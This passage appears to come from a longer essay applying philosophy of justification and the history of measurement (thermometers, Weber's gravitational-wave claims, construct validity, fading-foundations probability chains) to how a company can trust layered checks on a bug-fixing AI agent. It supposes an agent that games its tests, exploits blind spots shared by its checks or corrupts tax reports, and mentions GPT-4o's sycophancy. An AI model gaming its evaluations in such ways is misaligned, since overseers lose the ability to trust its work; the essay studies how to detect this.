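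### Three replies to the regress

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, trace this kind of questioning to the sceptics of ancient Greece. Someone who must give a reason for every reason can stop at a claim that has no further support, argue in a circle, or go on forever. The sceptics rejected all three options and suspended judgment, though they still let custom and appearances guide their actions. Later philosophers have defended each option.

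Foundationalists accept some claims without further support. For example, an engineer who deletes the line that subtracts the discount knows without a panel that the program is now broken. The company could build on such judgments, but they cover very little, and they don't include the claim that the agent fixes bugs as users wanted. If the company instead stops at its engineers' panel, the sceptic will ask why it stopped there. A good answer would be further support for the panel, so the panel would not be the foundation, and without an answer the choice looks arbitrary.

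Coherentists hold that beliefs support one another as a system. The company's tests expose the engineers' mistakes, the engineers find faults in the tests, and the company trusts both because their results fit together. Bertrand Russell objected in 1906 that false claims can fit together too. Bishop Stubbs died in his bed, but a novelist could write a consistent account of his execution for murder. As Atkinson and Peijnenburg report, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann later showed that a more coherent set of claims is not always more likely to be true. Agreement between the company's checks is therefore evidence of learning only to the extent that, if the agent had migrated, the checks would have disagreed or all given it a failing result.

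Infinitists, led by the philosopher Peter Klein, accept that the chain of justification has no end. For the company, this would mean that the latest check could always be validated by another one. Nobody can run infinitely many checks, but Klein replies that a person only has to follow the chain as far as is necessary in the situation. That helps the company only if the checks it never runs could not overturn the results it already has.

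### Ranking thermometers without a true temperature

Physicists once had the same problem with temperature. Hasok Chang's history *Inventing Temperature* (2004) explains why they could not test a thermometer against the true temperature. They had to know how the liquid expands as it warms to convert the height of the column into a temperature, but they could not find out how it expands without already knowing the temperature.

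The choice of liquid made a large difference. Lecture slides from NYU reproduce Chang's comparison of thermometers that all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to rank thermometers without knowing any true temperatures. He tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed, a property he called comparability. A bath of oil has only one temperature at a time, so if two mercury thermometers give different readings in it, at least one is wrong. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers still agreed when Regnault changed the density of the air inside them, so he preferred them.

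Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes comparability as a minimal condition for treating temperature as a measurable quantity. It also stresses that Regnault had no final proof, because he could always have varied something else. At some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough to build on.

The company can test its model judges in the same way. It can have a judge grade 100 patches, then grade them again with the comments removed. Removing comments doesn't change what a program does, so if the judge is asked only whether the repair works, a changed verdict means that one of the two is wrong, even if the company doesn't know which patches are good. If the verdict changes on 12 patches, the judge has made at least 12 errors in 200 verdicts, or 6%.

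In what Chang calls *epistemic iteration*, people use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the new standard to correct the old. People first judged heat by touch, and they trusted early instruments because the readings mostly agreed with touch. But if someone holds one hand in cold water and the other in hot, then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second. The instrument gives a single reading, so people came to trust it over their hands.

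William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature by the theory of heat instead of the behaviour of any particular substance. He and James Joule used ordinary thermometers to measure how real gases depart from the theory's ideal gas, and used the results to correct gas thermometers. The method was circular but still informative, because it could have failed. The corrections might have been so large that the original measurements were useless, but they turned out to be small.

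### Consistent instruments with a shared error

Comparability reveals only errors that differ between instruments. Suppose air expanded so that every air thermometer read 52 when the true temperature was 50. Regnault would have found perfect agreement however often he changed the glass and the density. According to the NYU slides on a later chapter, he did not show that air expands evenly with temperature, and he tested comparability only up to about 340°C. Similarly, a model judge that never changes its verdict may miss a corrupted tax report every time.

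Agreement between instruments that work differently is better evidence. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His scale put the melting point of cast iron at nearly 18,000°F, while the modern figure is a little over 2,000°F. His critics used other methods, such as the expansion of air and the time a hot object takes to cool. According to the slides, Chang thinks each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with one another.

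The critics were right that Wedgwood's temperatures were far too high. Their agreement was much stronger evidence than readings from ten more clay thermometers would have been, because gas expansion and cooling are different physical processes, and mistakes about the two would be unlikely to produce the same wrong temperature.

### The experimenters' regress

In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. His detectors were large aluminium bars that should vibrate very slightly when a wave passes. Other groups built similar bars and found nothing. Either their detectors were worse than Weber's, or his signals were not gravitational waves.

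The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *Changing Order* (1985) that experiments alone could not settle whether detectable gravitational waves were reaching the Earth. Researchers needed a good detector to find out, but they could judge a detector only by whether it gave the right result, which depended on whether the waves were there. Collins calls this circle the *experimenters' regress*.

Physicists tried to escape it by calibrating the bars with known pulses of energy. The critics' method of analysis detected these pulses better than Weber's. Weber replied that real waves might have a different shape, which his method would detect better. Collins concludes that calibration assumes the artificial signal resembles the real one, and that physicists ended the dispute by coming to agree on whose work to trust. The company makes a similar assumption when it plants known exploits to estimate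 how many unknown ones its checks would miss.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, disputes this in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994). He points out that the critics also applied Weber's method to their own data and still found nothing, so their choice of method did not explain the disagreement. Weber had also reported simultaneous signals in his detector and another group's, but because of a time-zone mix-up, the recordings he compared were more than four hours apart. His procedure therefore produced false positives, whatever shape real waves have.

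The company could run a similar test on its model judge by pairing each patch with a complaint about an unrelated bug. If the judge often accepts a currency fix as a solution to the discount problem, the company can tell without an answer key that the judge is unreliable.

Franklin has the better case that evidence settled the dispute, since several separate findings counted against Weber. Collins is right that none was decisive alone, and Weber never accepted the verdict. In 2015 the far more sensitive LIGO observatory detected gravitational waves much too weak for Weber's bars to register. This supports the critics, but physicists' trust in LIGO also depends on calibration and on agreement between separate detectors.

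### When a test outranks its first criterion

People may first trust a quick check because it agrees with a more laborious one, then come to trust the quick check more. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of Alfred Binet's intelligence test. Psychologists first valued it because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. Later, if a child scored very highly but three teachers called the child stupid, psychologists looked for something that had distorted the teachers' judgment or held back the child's schoolwork, rather than concluding that the test had failed.

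Cronbach and Meehl justify this reversal with a *nomological network*, which Reynolds describes as the relations that a quality like intelligence should have to tasks, processes and outside criteria. If a test's scores fit many of these predicted relations, the test may have more support than the judgments that first validated it. Cronbach and Meehl compare this to thermometers replacing the sense of touch.

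Suppose the company first trusted its hidden tests because they agreed with the engineers. Over the next year, the two disagree on 40 patches, and customers' accounts later show that the tests were right about 30 of them. The next time they disagree on a similar patch, the company has reason to suspect the engineers first. Something like this happened with the FrontierMath benchmark, where an AI-assisted review led to corrections in problems that expert mathematicians had written and checked.

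If the company assumes that its tests are right, it may dismiss the engineers' objections just when the agent has begun to corrupt tax reports. OpenAI made a related mistake with GPT-4o when it gave users' approval more weight than expert testers' doubts. The record of 30 in 40 also comes from an earlier agent's patches, so after more training the company should investigate disagreements again, using evidence from neither the tests nor the engineers.

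### An endless chain with a definite probability

These histories show people making progress without a final standard, but not how much confidence a chain of checks with no final one can justify. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1929 that it could justify none, because every probability must rest on something certain. He thought the probabilities multiply along the chain, so if each claim is 90% likely given the next one, ten links would leave 35% and endlessly many would leave zero.

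Lewis had overlooked that a claim can be true even if its support is false. Hans Reichenbach pointed this out to him and to Russell, who had made the same mistake in a 1948 book. Russell admitted the mistake. Lewis doubted that the correction would help and challenged Reichenbach to prove that such a chain could have a probability above zero. Reichenbach died in 1953 without publishing an answer, but Atkinson and Peijnenburg supply one.

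Let A₀ be the claim that the company's engineers are reliable, A₁ the claim that the audit used to validate them is reliable, A₂ the same claim about the check used to validate the audit, and so on. Suppose each claim has a probability of 0.9 if the next one is true and 0.2 if it is false. By the rule of total probability,

P(A₀) = 0.9 × P(A₁) + 0.2 × (1 − P(A₁)) = 0.2 + 0.7 × P(A₁).

The same formula gives P(A₁) in terms of P(A₂), and P(A₂) in terms of P(A₃). Substituting these gives

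P(A₀) = 0.34 + 0.49 × P(A₂) = 0.438 + 0.343 × P(A₃).

If the company knows nothing about A₃, the probability of A₃ could be anything from 0 to 1. The probability that the engineers are reliable then lies between 0.438 and 0.781. This range shrinks as the chain gets longer.

| Links | Lowest P(A₀) | Highest P(A₀) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.340 | 0.830 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.781 |
| 5 | 0.555 | 0.723 |
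| 10 | 0.648 | 0.676 |
| No end | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations". If α is the probability of a claim when the next one is true and β its probability when the next one is false, the limit is

β / (1 − α + β),

which is two thirds here. The far end of the chain stops mattering, so the company does not need a certain starting point to reach a definite probability. It doesn't need infinitely many checks either, since ten links fix the answer to within three percentage points.

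But the chain's limit can be low. If β were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the limit would be one in six, even though each claim would still be 90% likely if the next were true. If the company's engineers are two-thirds likely to be reliable, their approval raises the probability of learning from 50% to only 76%. With the losses assumed earlier, the company should accept an agent only if that probability is at least 83.3%, so it would have to be about 85% sure that its engineers are reliable.

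In some chains, the far end matters however long the chain is. This happens when α approaches 1 and β approaches 0 fast enough along the chain, so that the truth of each claim comes to depend almost entirely on the truth of the next. In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, the probability of the first claim approaches 3/8 plus half the probability of the claim at the far end, so it could be anywhere from 0.375 to 0.875. The company would be in this position if it treated each check as almost worthless without the next one and almost infallible with it.

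### Where the links get their support

The figures 0.9 and 0.2 need support too. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* accepts that infinitely many conditional probabilities could justify a claim, but considers this consistent with foundationalism. On that view, the conditional probabilities could themselves be the foundation.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that conditional probabilities differ from traditional foundations, because a conditional probability is only how likely one thing is if another is true. They also argue that these probabilities can come from observation. In their main example, a bacterium is more likely to have a certain trait if its mother had it than if she didn't, and biologists can measure both probabilities by counting offspring. This evidence distinguishes the chain of ancestors from a fairy tale about inherited magic. If somebody questions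 a conditional probability, a further chain can support it. Atkinson and Peijnenburg argue that the influence of the foundations also fades in the branching networks that result. They do not try to refute a sceptic who doubts all observation.

The reply works better for bacteria than for checks, because a biologist can see whether a mother and her offspring have the trait. To measure the 0.9, the company would need cases where it knew whether an audit was reliable and whether the engineers it validated were. It can get some evidence from planted faults and known-good repairs, but only for the kinds of patch those controls represent.

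Longer chains can't make up for poor estimates of these probabilities. If both figures could be off by 0.05 either way, the limit could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.83. The company would therefore gain more from measuring the links it already has than from adding another check at the top.

### Certainty and graded confidence

The company can't be certain of its results, because it can't rule out an error that every check shares. But that doesn't mean the checks are badly wrong. Even optimising a proxy directly does harm only under certain conditions. Neth gives an example with two valuable features, x and y, whose total is the true value. Limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. Maximising x alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If both features start at 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. Knowing that x is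 a proxy is therefore not enough to predict whether maximising it will raise or lower the total.

To defeat graded confidence as well, the critic needs at least one of these further assumptions:

1. A check supports nothing until somebody has established its reliability.
2. The checks would give the same verdicts whether the agent had learned or migrated.
3. Nobody can put any limits on the probabilities that connect one check to the next.
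4. Earlier comparisons between checks are no guide to the agent's current patches.

The first is a philosophical principle, and the example of the engineers who are 70% likely to be reliable counts against it. The principle would also have prevented physicists from learning anything from their early thermometers. A thorough sceptic may accept that consequence, but then the objection applies to all measurement and gives the company no special reason to distrust its checks.

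The other three are factual claims about a particular ladder. If the second were true, every exploit would lie in the checks' shared blind spot. A smaller blind spot would only limit how high confidence can go. If the checks catch planted exploits, the claim is false for exploits of that kind. If the third were true, the probability that the engineers are reliable could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The company's controls narrow that range, though it may still be wide.

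The fourth is the hardest to exclude, because it would be a problem even if the checks had never made a mistake. Reynolds explains it with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and, equally well, the hypothesis that emeralds first examined after a certain date will be blue. Similarly, a perfect record on discount bugs fits both "the agent repairs invoicing bugs" and "the agent repairs bugs like the ones in our tests". More tests of the same kind may never distinguish between these explanations.

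Reynolds recommends sampling from the cases that the claim covers and varying whatever might change the result. The company could draw bug reports at random from all its customers and include some involving currencies and tax rules that its tests have never covered. If the agent's patches still satisfy the engineers and the accountant, the narrower hypothesis becomes less plausible. After a large change in training, the company has little evidence against the fourth assumption until its engineers review some of the new patches.
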